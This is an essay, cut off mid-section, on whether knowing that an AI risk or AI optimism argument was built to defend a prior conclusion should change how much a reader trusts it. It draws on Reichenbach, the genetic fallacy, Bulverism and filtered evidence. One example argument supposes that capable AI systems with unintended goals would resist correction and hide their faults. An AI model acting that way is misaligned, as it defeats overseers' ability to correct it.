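# Does it matter whether an argument about AI risk was built to defend a prior conclusion?

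## What is the difference between how an argument was found and whether it holds?

An *AI risk argument* is an argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe for humanity. An *AI optimism argument* is an argument that such a catastrophe is unlikely, or that ordinary measures will prevent it. People on each side say that the other side chose its conclusion first and found the reasons afterwards. This claim is about an argument's *provenance*, meaning who made it, why, in what order and after how much searching. The claim may well be true of some arguments on both sides, but it is much less clear what would follow about AI. The answer depends on distinctions that philosophers of science drew for other purposes.

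Suppose a reader with no settled view reads an essay arguing that AI catastrophe is a real possibility. She checks each step, finds nothing wrong and is fairly persuaded. She later learns that the author had been certain of the conclusion for years before he wrote the essay, and had looked for arguments to persuade other people. The essay hasn't changed, and the steps she checked still follow. Yet she may feel some urge to take back part of her agreement, and she could feel the same about a reassuring essay whose author had always been sure that AI would turn out fine.

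In her unease, she conflates how this author came to hold and defend this view with whether the reasons in the essay support its conclusion.

### Reichenbach's two contexts

In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach gave these two questions their usual names, the *context of discovery* and the *context of justification*. He observed that people, scientists as much as anyone else, think vaguely and unsteadily and skip steps that a full statement of the case would need. No theory of knowledge could be both logically complete and faithful to thinking like this, so he left actual thinking to psychology. The theory of knowledge would instead study the *rational reconstruction*, a set of justifiable steps that leads from the thinker's starting point to his result and replaces the links he really used. Reichenbach's example was a mathematician who presents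 a theorem to the public differently from how he found it.

Reichenbach also set aside facts about scientists that are not part of the content of their science. He remarked that astronomers are frequently musical and generally belong to the bourgeoisie, but that neither fact is part of astronomy. An AI researcher's employer or circle of friends would presumably belong to the same category.

As the terms are now commonly used, the context of discovery is how people came to think of a claim or argument and adopt it, and the context of justification is whether the reasons they offer support it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, the two need not occur at different times, and philosophers who distinguish them do not usually assume that a theory is complete before anyone begins to assess it.

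In *On the Fall of Reichenbach’s Contexts* (2018), Monica Aufrecht argues that Reichenbach did not use the terms "discovery" and "justification" quite as they are commonly used. On her reading, he described four tasks. A psychologist describes how the scientist really thought. A philosopher writes a cleaned-up reconstruction of that thinking, criticises it, and gives advice on choices that evidence cannot decide, such as whether to measure in metres or feet. The contrast between discovery and justification separates only the psychologist's description from the philosopher's reconstruction, and criticism falls outside both contexts. Her main evidence is that Reichenbach introduces the two terms while explaining the reconstruction, turns to criticism in the next paragraph as an additional purpose, and apparently does not use the terms again for some three hundred pages. She also points to his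 postulate of correspondence, which requires the reconstruction to stay true to what the thinker meant, so that any blunder in the original reasoning remains in the reconstruction, where it is easier to see.

Other scholars read him differently. Don Howard, in *Lost Wanderers in the Forest of Knowledge*, puts the critical task entirely within the context of justification. García and Ilcic (2025), in *The good old discovery-justification distinction*, accept that the terms belong to the descriptive stage but do not think this makes them less important to justifying knowledge.

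The disagreement is narrow, and Aufrecht's reading is useful whoever is right about the text, because it identifies a step that people tend to miss. After learning how an author arrived at an argument, and before judging it, someone has to set the argument out as clearly as possible, including its mistakes. A reader who dismisses an essay on hearing that its author was committed to the conclusion skips this step. A published essay is also already something like a reconstruction. People write essays from premises to conclusion, so an essay's order is no evidence of the order in which its author came to believe things.

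### Must the two questions have separate answers?

Karl Popper had drawn a similar line in 1934, in the German original of *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959). He used Kant's terms, *quid facti* for questions of fact and *quid juris* for questions of validity. How a new idea occurs to somebody, whether it is a musical theme or a scientific theory, is a question of fact. It may interest psychologists, but Popper considered it irrelevant to the logical analysis of knowledge. Questions of validity concern whether a statement can be justified or tested, and whether it depends on other statements or contradicts them.

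Philosophers have not always thought that how a claim was found is irrelevant to whether it holds. Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, recounts a history by the philosopher Larry Laudan, in which Bacon, Descartes, Leibniz and Newton all held that a theory was justified by the way it was reached, which had to be logical inference from observations. Popper scornfully called this proof by pedigree. The opposite view, that an idea's merit does not depend on how anyone arrived at it, became widely accepted in the nineteenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when more philosophers came to think that scientists should judge theories by comparing their consequences with observation.

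A weaker distinction is enough for the reader's problem. Paul Hoyningen-Huene had earlier identified seven versions of the distinction between discovery and justification, including a sequence in time and a division of labour between historians and philosophers. In *Context of Discovery versus Context of Justification and Thomas Kuhn* (2006), he looked for the part that no critic had attacked. His answer was the "lean" distinction, which separates a descriptive perspective, concerned with what happened, from a normative one, concerned with how well a claim meets standards such as truth, reproducibility or plausibility. Aufrecht quotes a formulation by Thomas Sturm and Gerd Gigerenzer, in which one can ask of any claim *p* both "How did someone come to accept that p?" and "Is p justified?"

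How an argument was found and whether it holds are different questions, and the lean distinction is only that they differ. It leaves open whether the answer to the first can be evidence about the second, which Hoyningen-Huene treats as a matter for further discussion. That should stay open, because a thing's origin can be useful to know when we can't test the thing itself. For example, an engineer who can't test whether a bridge will carry a lorry would still want to know where the builder bought the steel.

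The lean version also avoids the best-known criticism of the distinction. In a 1962 passage that García and Ilcic quote, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn objected that distinctions of this kind are part of a particular theory of knowledge rather than neutral starting points, and that historians may test that theory against what scientists have done. His objection has force against the larger claims that research divides into a discovery phase and a justification phase, that discovery has no structure for logic to study, and that logic alone is enough to understand justification. Aufrecht reports that Hoyningen-Huene concluded that Kuhn never challenged the lean version.

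The distinction's own origins are open to suspicion, because Reichenbach may have had motives for wanting it that were not reasons for thinking it correct. According to Howard, Reichenbach's unnamed target was Otto Neurath, a Marxist economist on the left wing of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers of science. Neurath thought that social and political values help scientists choose between theories when the evidence doesn't settle the matter, and that scientists should be open about this. Howard has also suggested, in work that Aufrecht discusses, that the distinction served as a defence against accusations of "Jewish science", because it separates the assessment of a theory from the person who proposed it.

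The distinction's origin doesn't make it any less sound. A physicist's ancestry has no bearing on whether relativity is true, and treating an idea's origin as proof for or against it is the *genetic fallacy*. Howard still finds the history useful because it shows which questions philosophers stopped asking once they had adopted the distinction.

### Four ways of starting from the conclusion

The complaint that someone started from the conclusion is hard to assess because it can refer to at least four ways of working, two of which are ordinary good practice.

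Mathematicians sometimes believe a conjecture before they can prove it. Suppose someone adding up odd numbers notices that 1 + 3 = 4, that 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and that 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. She guesses that the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*², and sets out to prove it. The next odd number after the first *n* is 2*n* + 1, and *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)², so if the pattern holds for one number, it holds for the next. It holds for 1, so it holds for every whole number after it. She reached her conclusion before she had a proof, and she hoped all along that it was true. Nobody holds this against the theorem, because anyone can check every step of the proof.

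The counterpart in the sciences is a hypothesis that is tested later. William Whewell, a nineteenth-century philosopher of science, thought that every discovery began with a "happy thought" whose origin nobody could trace, and that verification came at the end. Popper likewise begins with an idea "put up tentatively, and not yet justified in any way". The scientist deduces predictions from it, preferring those that the current theory contradicts, and compares them with experimental results.

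A prior commitment can lead someone to a good idea or a bad one. In one of Aufrecht's examples, sun-worship inspired Johannes Kepler to put the sun at the centre of the earth's orbit, and he then laboured to work out the orbit's shape. In another, Trofim Lysenko wanted to feed the masses and used Marxist theory to guide his search for new ways to grow wheat. Kepler's astronomy matched observations of the sky and Lysenko's wheat failed, but knowing that both men started from a prior commitment would not have shown whose work would succeed.

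People can start out testing a hypothesis and later stop, even though its origin hasn't changed. Popper describes people who see it as their job to defend a successful theory against criticism. When an experiment contradicts the theory, they can always reply that the result is unreliable, or that the discrepancy is only apparent and will disappear as understanding advances. He says defenders of Newtonian mechanics often used both replies against Einstein. Either reply may sometimes be correct, but someone who would give it to every contrary result is no longer testing the theory.

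A *commissioned case* differs in that the author is hired to argue for a given conclusion. A defence barrister's speech is one example, and a report that a trade association orders from a consultant may be another. The author need not believe the conclusion, and would have argued the opposite for a client on the other side. Everyone in a courtroom knows this, which prevents much of the harm, but readers of a commissioned report may not know it if the report reads like independent research.

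In a *rationalisation*, the author believes the conclusion, but is sustained in that belief by something other than the stated reasons, such as loyalty to friends, a salary or temperament. The reasons come afterwards, and the author may sincerely mistake them for the cause of the belief. One symptom is that when a critic refutes a reason, the author finds another and keeps the belief. This symptom is not proof of rationalisation, because a person with five good independent reasons will also keep her belief after losing one.

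These people differ in what they would do if the support for their conclusion turned out to be poor. The woman with the odd numbers would have given up her guess on finding a counterexample, and an honest tester gives up a hypothesis whose predictions fail. The barrister and the rationaliser would keep defending their conclusions. A *conclusion-first argument*, in the sense worth complaining about, is one whose maker settled on the conclusion before looking for reasons and would have kept it even if the reasons had been poor. Someone who argues this way is an *advocate*, and someone who lets the reasons decide the conclusion is an *inquirer*.

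By that standard, the reader of the essay does not yet know enough to complain. Its author was certain of the conclusion before he wrote, but so is a biology teacher preparing a lesson on evolution. The author may have weighed the evidence carefully years ago and now be looking for clearer ways to explain it. His prior belief meets at most half of the definition. The other half concerns what he would have done in circumstances that may never have arisen, which is much harder to find out.

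### An argument from each side

People on both sides of the AI debate argue their case in many ways. The two examples below each condense a common line of thought from one side and are not direct quotations.

The risk specimen:

- R1. Developers will build highly capable AI systems that pursue goals.
- R2. People cannot reliably specify the goals they want such systems to have, or verify the goals that the systems do have, so some of these systems will have goals that nobody intended.
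- R3. Highly capable systems with unintended goals will resist correction, because correction would prevent them from reaching those goals.
- R4. If highly capable systems with unintended goals resist correction, there is a substantial chance of a catastrophe for humanity.
- RC. So advanced AI has a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe for humanity.

The optimism specimen:

- O1. Developers will deploy AI gradually, each generation of systems being only somewhat more capable than the last.
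- O2. Under gradual deployment, dangerous faults will show up first as visible failures that do limited harm.
- O3. Developers have strong commercial incentives to make their systems reliable, and so to repair visible failures.
- O4. Where failures are visible and the incentives to repair them are strong, developers will almost certainly correct dangerous faults before any system can cause a catastrophe.
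- OC. So the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe for humanity is small.

An argument is *valid* when its conclusion must be true if all its premises are true, and *sound* when it is valid and all its premises are true. Both specimens are valid, or nearly so. Their conclusions contradict each other, so they cannot both be sound, and at least one of the eight premises is false. R3 and O2 are natural premises to check. A system that resists correction might also hide its faults, leaving developers no small failures to learn from. But if developers see such resistance early, in systems too weak to do much damage, the optimist can treat it as one more visible failure.

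An argument's soundness does not depend on who made it. R3 is true or false according to how capable systems behave, whatever the fears or career of the person who first wrote it down. If R3 is false, the risk specimen is unsound, but RC may still be true for some other reason. Showing that the argument had a dubious motive would do even less to refute RC.

Readers need to ask where an argument came from because they usually cannot see directly whether it is sound. The reader can check at her desk that RC follows from R1 to R4, but she cannot check R2 there, because it depends on technical methods she has never used. If she accepted R2, she probably did so because the author seemed to know. Strictly speaking, an *argument* gives her reasons she can weigh without trusting the speaker, while *testimony* gives her the speaker's word. How much that word is worth depends on what he knows and on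 whether he would have said something different if the facts had been different.

Nearly every persuasive essay combines claims the reader can check with claims she takes on trust. An author might support O2 with examples of faults that engineers caught early, and the reader then trusts him not to have left out the ones they missed. If she learns that he was already committed to his conclusion, that bears only on the parts she took on his word, not on what she has fully checked for herself.

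A *likelihood ratio* puts a number on what that word is worth. It is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. The reader multiplies the odds she gave the claim beforehand by this ratio, and the product is the odds she should give it afterwards:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

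Suppose she starts with 50% confidence in R2, or odds of 1 to 1, and then reads the author's assertion of it. She takes him for an inquirer who would assert R2 with probability 80% if it were true and 20% if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 20 = 4, so her odds become 4 to 1 and her confidence rises to 80%. She then learns of his commitment and decides that he would have asserted R2 with probability 60% even if it were false. The ratio drops to 80 ÷ 60, or about 1.3, and her confidence should be about 57%. If he had been equally likely to assert R2 whether or not it was true, the ratio would be 1 and her confidence should return to 50%. It should not fall lower, because his assertion would then be no evidence for or against R2.

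## When is it a fallacy to judge a claim by its origin?

If a reader learns that an author would have asserted R2 whether or not it was true, she should return to the confidence she had before she read him. People who accuse an opponent of starting from the conclusion often go further and count the accusation against the conclusion itself. They treat a worried researcher's taste for science fiction as a reason to think AI is safe, or an executive's shares in an AI company as a reason to think it is dangerous. Both inferences commit the genetic fallacy. Yet some inferences from the origin of a belief to its truth are good, and telling them from the bad ones takes some care.

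*Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, credits the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel with coining the term and gives a clear case of the mistake. Researchers in Nazi Germany discovered that smoking harms bystanders, and when Western countries later considered smoking bans, the tobacco industry asked whether they wanted to follow in the Nazis' footsteps. This was a bad argument because there is overwhelming independent evidence that passive smoking is harmful. If the only evidence had come from researchers nobody trusted, it would have been sensible to hesitate, but not to conclude that smoke is harmless.

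Cohen and Nagel's 1934 textbook, *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method*, describes a mistake of method in which people suppose that the history of a science, art or institution "can take the place of a logical analysis" of its structure (quoted in Andrew Ward's 2010 *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*). For example, explaining how geometry grew out of land surveying does not explain which theorems follow from which axioms.

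The term "genetic fallacy" now usually refers to judging whether a belief is true by its origin. Kevin Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, found that some logic textbooks count any such judgement as fallacious, while others count only the rejection of a belief. Klement noticed that the usual explanation, that origins are irrelevant, would rule out accepting a belief because of its origin as much as rejecting it. A politician may support gun control only because she read in a study that she would otherwise lose the election, and that doesn't make her position wrong. Another may support it even though she loses campaign donations, which is brave but doesn't make her position right.

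### Bulverism

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, named one version of the mistake "Bulverism." In a passage of his essay of that name that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, he complains that people assume without discussion that a man is wrong, and then distract him from this by explaining how he became so silly. Lewisiana, a website of notes on Lewis's work, dates the essay to 1941. According to Leadership University's *C. S. Lewis Among the Postmodernists*, his targets were Freudian and Marxist critics of religious belief.

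Lewis compares checking a belief to checking a sum, where the only way to find out whether the answer is right is to work through it. He thinks people should first use logic to find out which arguments fail, and only then look for the psychological causes of the errors.

Bulverism is easy to commit in arguments about AI. One person says, "You only expect a catastrophe because you grew up on films about killer robots." Another says, "You only think AI is safe because you own shares in it." Either may be right about how the other formed their belief, but neither has addressed whether capable systems will resist correction or whether dangerous faults will show up early.

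Every belief has causes, so anyone can try to dismiss an opponent's belief by pointing to them. A comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes Lewis's remark that a Bulverist tries to show that "the other man has causes and not reasons", and that his own side has reasons and not causes. Lewis regarded a reason as a special kind of cause, so finding a cause for someone's belief doesn't show that he had no reason for it. Ward borrows an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which a clunking noise both causes and justifies a driver's belief that her car needs servicing.

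Lewis's advice works well for people who can check a claim themselves, but it is less helpful to a reader who cannot test R2 and is told to accept it because experts do. Lewis says that anyone who tries to find tainted beliefs by speculating about the thinkers' wishes is making a fool of himself. That goes too far when someone offers the thinkers' belief as the evidence, because how they came to believe it is then part of the argument.

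### Klement's argument forms

Klement set out several ways of reasoning from the origin of a belief to its truth or falsity. Some are strictly valid, while others are *strong*, meaning that true premises make the conclusion probable but do not guarantee it. In the table, *p* is the person's belief.

| What the arguer claims | What the arguer concludes | Valid or strong? |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that *p* helped to cause the belief | *p* is true | Valid |
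| A reliable process, one that yields far more true beliefs than false ones, produced the belief | *p* is true | Strong |
| A fact that makes *p* false helped to cause the belief | *p* is false | Valid |
| An anti-reliable process, one that yields far more false beliefs than true ones, produced the belief | *p* is false | Strong |
| Some other fact *q* helped to cause the belief, and if *q* then *p* is certain or likely | *p* is true | Valid if *q* guarantees *p*, otherwise strong |
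| The best explanation of the belief is that the fact that *p* helped to cause it, or that a reliable process produced it | *p* is true | Strong |
| Someone has argued from the best explanation of a belief, but that explanation is not the best one | That person's argument is unsound | Valid |

Klement's stock example is his belief that a cat is on a mat. If the cat's being there helped cause the belief, then the cat must be there. This argument is valid but almost useless, since anyone who knows that the cat on the mat caused the belief already knows where the cat is. An argument from a reliable process avoids this problem. People with good eyesight who look at a cat from a few feet away in daylight are nearly always right about where it is. Somebody in another room who knows only that Klement formed his belief this way can infer that the cat is probably on the mat.

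A fact can cause a belief in its opposite only in strange circumstances, which Klement hopes are rare. He imagines a set of mirrors that makes things under the mat appear to be on top of it. The cat's being under the mat would then cause him to believe that it was on the mat, and anyone who knew about the mirrors could conclude that he was wrong.

People seldom know how a belief arose, so they usually infer its cause. Writing before the 2004 Olympics, Klement imagined being sure that Athens would host them without remembering how he had learned this. He knew that he rarely formed such beliefs by guessing. The best explanation was that he had read or heard it somewhere reliable, so it was probably true. He calls this a *self-referential abductive argument*. Abduction is inference to the best explanation, and the argument is self-referential because it goes from the existence of a belief to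 the truth of that same belief. Klement sometimes calls such arguments valid, but strictly speaking they are only strong, because even the best available explanation can be false.

When someone uses the cause of a belief as a premise, a critic may dispute that premise. In one of Klement's examples, someone argues that historical Christianity is true because the life of Jesus best explains why whole communities came to believe the scriptures about him. A critic might reply that wishful thinking or pressure to conform explains their belief better. The critic commits no fallacy by concluding only that the argument fails, even though the reply sounds like a textbook genetic fallacy. Going on to conclude that Christianity is false would be a fallacy. Klement endorses neither the argument nor the reply.

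A Bulverist and a fair critic may therefore make the same remark about someone's upbringing or salary. Whether the remark is fair depends on what that person had argued and what the critic takes the remark to prove.

### Unreliable and anti-reliable origins

Klement thinks that facts about a belief's origin can support it much more often than they can refute it. Most bad ways of forming beliefs are unrelated to the truth rather than reliably wrong. His example is the magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. Someone who believes all its answers has poor grounds for his beliefs, but about half of them will be true.

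The toy is as likely to answer "yes" when the true answer is "no" as when it is "yes". The likelihood ratio is 1, so the answer should not change a listener's confidence. A process should lower her confidence only if it is more likely to produce the belief when the belief is false than when it is true. Klement suggests the example of a teenager who is determined to believe the opposite of whatever his parents believe. Suppose his parents get 80% of yes-or-no questions right, whichever answer is correct. The teenager will then believe a claim with probability 20% if it is true and 80% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 20 ÷ 80, or one quarter, so someone who began at 50% and heard that the teenager believed the claim should drop to 20%. Anyone who knew about his habit could learn as much from his beliefs as from his parents'.

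Klement also mentions an astrologer who makes very detailed predictions about somebody's life. They are nearly always false, so the astrologer counts as anti-reliable by Klement's definition. But his case differs from the teenager's, because predictions this detailed can go wrong in so many ways that they are nearly always false whoever makes them. The stars gave him no evidence for or against what he predicted, so a prediction that had one chance in a thousand of coming true before he made it has the same chance afterwards.

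People sometimes dismiss AI risk arguments by saying that prophecies of doom have always failed. Past failures may be a good reason to start with a low probability of catastrophe, but a reader who has already done so for that reason should not lower it again because an author reminds her of a prophet. Similarly, people may distrust an AI company's reassurances because companies in other industries called dangerous products safe. If a company calls every product safe, whether or not it is, its reassurance is evidence of neither safety nor danger.

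An anti-reliable origin, one that makes a claim more likely to be false, would have to be more unusual than advocacy. Suppose that companies commissioned reassuring reports only about products that their own engineers believed to be dangerous. A reassuring report would then be evidence that the product was dangerous. To use this against an argument for AI optimism, a critic would need evidence of when companies commission reports. Knowing that the author was an advocate would not be enough. An advocate would have defended his conclusion whether or not it was true, so his support for it is unreliable, but that does not make the conclusion likely to be false.

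### Arguing from what experts believe

People often defend a view about AI by pointing out who holds it. Some say that many leading researchers are worried, so there is probably something to worry about. Others say that most forecasters think catastrophe is unlikely, so it probably is. Anyone who argues this way without showing that the people cited have a good record on similar questions is assuming that the best explanation for their belief is that it is true.

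The researchers are supposedly worried because they have worked closely with AI systems and what they saw alarmed them. A critic can suggest other explanations. People who already feared AI may have been more likely to enter the field. Researchers may have picked up the worry from colleagues, or they may enjoy thinking that their work is powerful enough to end the world. The forecasters supposedly reached their views by applying their skill at predicting events to AI. A critic can suggest that skill at predicting next year's elections doesn't carry over to an event without precedent. The forecasters may also have copied one another, or may never have studied the technical arguments. These replies are fair in both cases because the speaker brought up the experts' beliefs and the critic is only disputing what produced them.

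Suppose a reader gives even odds to the claim that AI poses a substantial danger. She thinks there is a 90% chance that most leading researchers would be worried if it does, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. When she hears that most of them are worried, she multiplies her odds by 3 (90 ÷ 30), and her confidence rises to 75%. She then learns that people who feared AI were far more likely than others to join the field, so she raises her 30% estimate to 75%. The multiplier falls to 1.2 (90 ÷ 75), and her confidence should be about 55%. Copying among forecasters weakens evidence in a similar way, since a hundred forecasts copied from one person provide little more evidence than that person's forecast alone.

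A fair reply can still be weak. Klement requires the critic to give some reason for thinking that the proposed explanation is not the best, and it is always easy to think of an unflattering cause without evidence. Some alternative explanations also leave open whether good arguments led to the belief. If researchers joined the field because they were already worried, they may have become worried by reading good arguments. Facts about a person can also rule out an unflattering explanation. When a researcher gives up a large salary to warn people about AI, it is hard to argue that she does it for the money. That doesn't show that she is right, but it removes one alternative to the explanation that she saw something alarming.

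If the critics of both arguments succeed, the reader can learn nothing about AI from the researchers' worry or the forecasters' numbers. She then has to look at other evidence, including arguments like the two specimens.

The same replies don't work against the specimens, because the specimens are valid, while arguments from expert belief are at best strong. New information can ruin a strong argument without showing that any of its premises are false. In Klement's example, someone sees a man in a business suit walk into a convenience store and reasonably infers that he will buy something. The inference fails once we add that the man is wearing a ski mask and waving a pistol. New information can't ruin a valid argument in this way, because premises that guarantee a conclusion still guarantee it when another fact is added. Facts about the experts can therefore ruin an argument from their beliefs.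 But the risk specimen's premises, R1 to R4, don't mention anyone's beliefs, and RC follows from them even if the person who wrote them already feared AI. Likewise, the conclusion of the optimism specimen follows from its premises regardless of its author's shares.

But people have to support the premises somehow, and they often cite experts. If someone defends O4 by saying that most engineers trust their industry to fix its mistakes, it is fair to ask why the engineers trust it. The answer could remove that support for O4, but it would not show that O4 is false, and O4 might have other support.

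### What criticism of origins can achieve

In the journal *Informal Logic*, Ward uses an example to test whether explaining a claim's origin can refute it. A man with paranoid schizophrenia claims that someone is closely monitoring all his daily activities. A critic points out that he claims this mainly because of his illness, and concludes that it is false. The argument is invalid, since someone might be monitoring him anyway. It is also weak, because his illness may well lead people who care about him to watch him closely.

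The critic could make the argument valid by adding the premise that every claim a person makes mainly because of this illness is false. Ward replies that such premises are false, or at least need evidence that the critic rarely has. In another of his examples, a man believes that the cube root of 27 is 3 only because he hit his head as a child, but his belief is still true.

Ward nevertheless thinks that such criticism, which he calls *genealogical critique*, has a more modest use. The critic concludes that at least one premise of someone's argument is false or that nobody yet has good reason to accept it. Ward's main example is medical research. If a drug company pays for a study that favours its drug, it is appropriate to point out that funding sometimes influences published results. This doesn't show that the results are wrong, but it gives people a reason to examine the study's methods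 and claims more carefully. Even if the study turned out to be unsound, someone else might still have a sound argument for the drug. Ward concludes that critics have to make this kind of criticism case by case, and that it cannot discredit a whole tradition of inquiry.

A premise can lack support without being false, and knowing who paid for a study rarely shows that any particular premise is false. Knowing the funder mostly matters to readers who had been relying on the researchers' word and now need another reason to accept what they say.

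Matthieu Queloz (2018) argues in *How genealogies can affect the space of reasons* that drawing conclusions about justification from origins is a fallacy only when the facts about origins are irrelevant. People often disagree about which facts are relevant, but the question is fairly easy to settle for practices that claim authority because of how they came about, which Queloz calls *genetically justified*. A democratic decision is legitimate because voters made it by the proper procedure, and Catholic clergy trace their authority through an unbroken succession back to the Apostles. If the vote was rigged or the succession was broken, that authority is weaker to the same extent.

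Some claims about AI get their authority in the same way. People may give weight to a panel's forecast because its members reached their estimates independently, and they should give it less if the members didn't. Some authors also tell readers that they began as sceptics and that the evidence forced them to change their minds. They offer this history as a reason to trust them. If an author had settled on his conclusion before looking at any evidence, readers lose that reason and may also doubt his honesty. Readers still need to assess the arguments in the rest of his essay separately.

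Queloz is mainly interested in concepts and practices. He says that an inquiry into the origins of one can give people reasons to keep it, reasons to abandon it, or no reasons either way. He thinks people can live comfortably with the last result, because practices are neither true nor false, and a practice may suit people even if they could have had a different one. The same result is less comfortable for a belief, because beliefs are supposed to be true. A person who finds that nothing in the history of her belief favours it over its rivals has some reason to look for better support.

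Queloz gets from a practice's origin to a reason for keeping it by looking at its function. The philosopher E. J. Craig, for example, explained the concept of knowledge as a response to people's need for information. Anyone who still has that need has a reason to keep the concept. This inference requires that the need has lasted, and Nicholas Smyth, whom Queloz discusses, objects that it often hasn't. Philip Kitcher explained the origin of morality by its usefulness in groups of roughly 50 to 150 people who could expect to deal with each other again. Most people now live in far larger societies, so the explanation does not show that morality serves the same purpose today. Queloz answers that some needs, such as those for information or cooperation, are general enough to exist in any human society. *How far can genealogies affect the space of reasons?* (2024) adds that even a successful explanation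 of this kind is ambiguous about what it gives people reasons for.

Smyth's objection applies to a common way of explaining away fear of AI. Suppose early humans who feared powerful strangers were more likely to survive, and worry about AI comes from the same instinct. A critic may say that the instinct misfires when people apply it to machines. Someone else may answer that it is doing what it evolved to do. To settle this, they would have to find out whether highly capable AI systems share the features that made powerful strangers dangerous, such as having their own goals and being hard to stop. R1 to R3 are about those features, so the history of the instinct cannot replace an investigation of how AI systems behave.

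## How much does an advocate's argument prove before anyone checks it?

The fact that an advocate defends a conclusion is not evidence for or against it, but advocates usually offer facts and arguments too. These may be good even though the advocate chose them to persuade. A reader who hasn't yet checked any of them still has to decide how far they should change her mind.

### The two boxes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known authors of AI risk arguments, posed the problem in 2007 with a parable. Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and exactly one contains a diamond. Some signs suggest which one, but none is completely reliable. For instance, boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty boxes to have a blue stamp, and they may never be shiny. A clever arguer offers to argue for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B outbids the other. The arguer first writes at the bottom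 of a sheet of paper that box B therefore contains the diamond. Above this he lists the signs that favour box B, such as its blue stamp and the shininess of box A, and leaves out every sign that favours box A.

Yudkowsky argued that the sentence at the bottom, considered simply as ink on paper, is evidence of who bid more, because the bidding caused the arguer to write it. Across many such auctions, when the arguer writes down box B, the diamond is there some fixed proportion of the time, and nothing he then writes higher up the page can change that proportion. It might be above one half if owners with a good case are readier to pay for an advocate, or below one half if owners who fear that their box is empty bid more. If the owners can't read the signs, the sentence carries no information about the diamond.

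A curious inquirer first lists and weighs the signs on both boxes, and only then writes at the bottom of the page that box B has an 85% chance of containing the diamond. If the signs had been different, she would have written a different number, so someone who saw only her last line would still learn something about the boxes.

*Against the Bottom Line*, a forum post written in reply, objects that people can't argue without a conclusion in mind. Commenters answered that a conclusion isn't fixed in the parable's sense if the person would give it up when the reasoning failed a check, and the post's author agreed.

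The parable shows how much the last line proves. It is harder to judge how much the lines above it prove, because box B does have a blue stamp, and blue stamps are more common on boxes with diamonds.

### Updating on what someone chose to report

Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) considers the harder case in which the buyer can't look at the boxes herself, and the law forbids the arguer to say anything false but lets him leave things out. Everything he tells her is true, and each sign is some evidence for box B. But if she simply adds the signs up, an arguer with enough of them to choose from can make her believe whatever he likes. True information that someone chose to report because of the conclusion it favours is called *filtered evidence*. According to *Filtered Evidence*, a guide on LessWrong, the forum that hosts these essays, such evidence can be highly misleading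 but still useful to people who handle it carefully.

Yudkowsky's solution is that the buyer should update on both the fact she hears and the fact that a speaker with a particular policy told her. He illustrates this with a coin that is equally likely to land heads two thirds of the time or one third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The listener then has to judge how likely it is that the coin favours heads.

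Each head is twice as probable if the coin favours heads as if it favours tails, so each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. But the listener also has to know how the speaker decided which flips to mention. Zack Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, worked out the highest and lowest answers in this table, and the other two follow from the same arithmetic.

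| How the speaker chose what to report | What the listener can infer | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| He named the three flips in advance | Three heads | 2³ = 8 | 89% |
| He picked any three heads at random from those available | At least three heads in ten flips | 0.997 ÷ 0.701 = 1.42 | 59% |
| He reported the first three heads | Three heads and six tails | 2³ ÷ 2⁶ = 1/8 | 11% |
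| He reported every head | Three heads and seven tails | 2³ ÷ 2⁷ = 1/16 | 6% |

The speaker who picks any three heads to report is the closest to an ordinary advocate. A coin that favours heads gives him at least three heads in ten flips 99.7% of the time, but a coin that favours tails still does so 70.1% of the time. He can usually make his report whichever side the coin favours, so the report proves little. If the speaker who reports every head reports only three, he gives the listener strong evidence that the coin favours tails, because she can work out that the other seven flips were tails.

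Davis emphasises that a listener who knows the speaker's policy and reasons correctly is never misled by the selection. The danger is that she may be wrong about the policy. If she thinks the speaker named in advance the flips he would report, when he reported every head, she will be 89% confident when she should be 6% confident. With enough flips, the error can be as large as the speaker wants. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time will produce about 100 tails in ten thousand flips, and a speaker trusted to be impartial could list those tails and convince everyone that the coin strongly favours tails.

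Another of Yudkowsky's examples is the Monty Hall problem. A prize is in one of three rooms, a contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2 to show an empty room. The odds depend on how the host chooses which door to open, even though the contestant sees the same empty room in each case. If he always opens an empty room that she didn't choose, picking at random when there are two, the prize is behind door 3 with probability two thirds and she should switch. If he always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, the two remaining doors are equally likely. If he opens a door only when she has already picked the prize, it is behind door 1 and she should stay.

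In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern examine when a listener may treat being told something as if she had simply learned that it was true. She may do so only if the speaker was equally likely to say it in every situation in which it would have been true. Statisticians call this condition *coarsening at random*, and the paper shows that it holds rather infrequently. In one example, a jailer knows which one of three prisoners, a, b and c, will escape execution. Prisoner a asks him to name one of the other two who will die. If the jailer avoids naming c whenever he can, but names c, then b must be the one who is spared. Prisoner a can therefore infer that he will die too, which he could not infer from the mere fact that c will die.

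An advocate who reports everything in his favour also violates the condition. He would have reported more favourable facts if he had known of more, so the length of his list is informative even to a listener who already knew everything on it.

### How hard did he look?

An advocate for a conclusion about AI has more freedom than someone reporting coin flips, because he can invent new arguments. If one doesn't persuade his friends, he can drop it and try another. The number of arguments he tries before choosing one to present is his *search effort*. The same argument can be stronger or weaker evidence for a reader depending on the search effort behind it.

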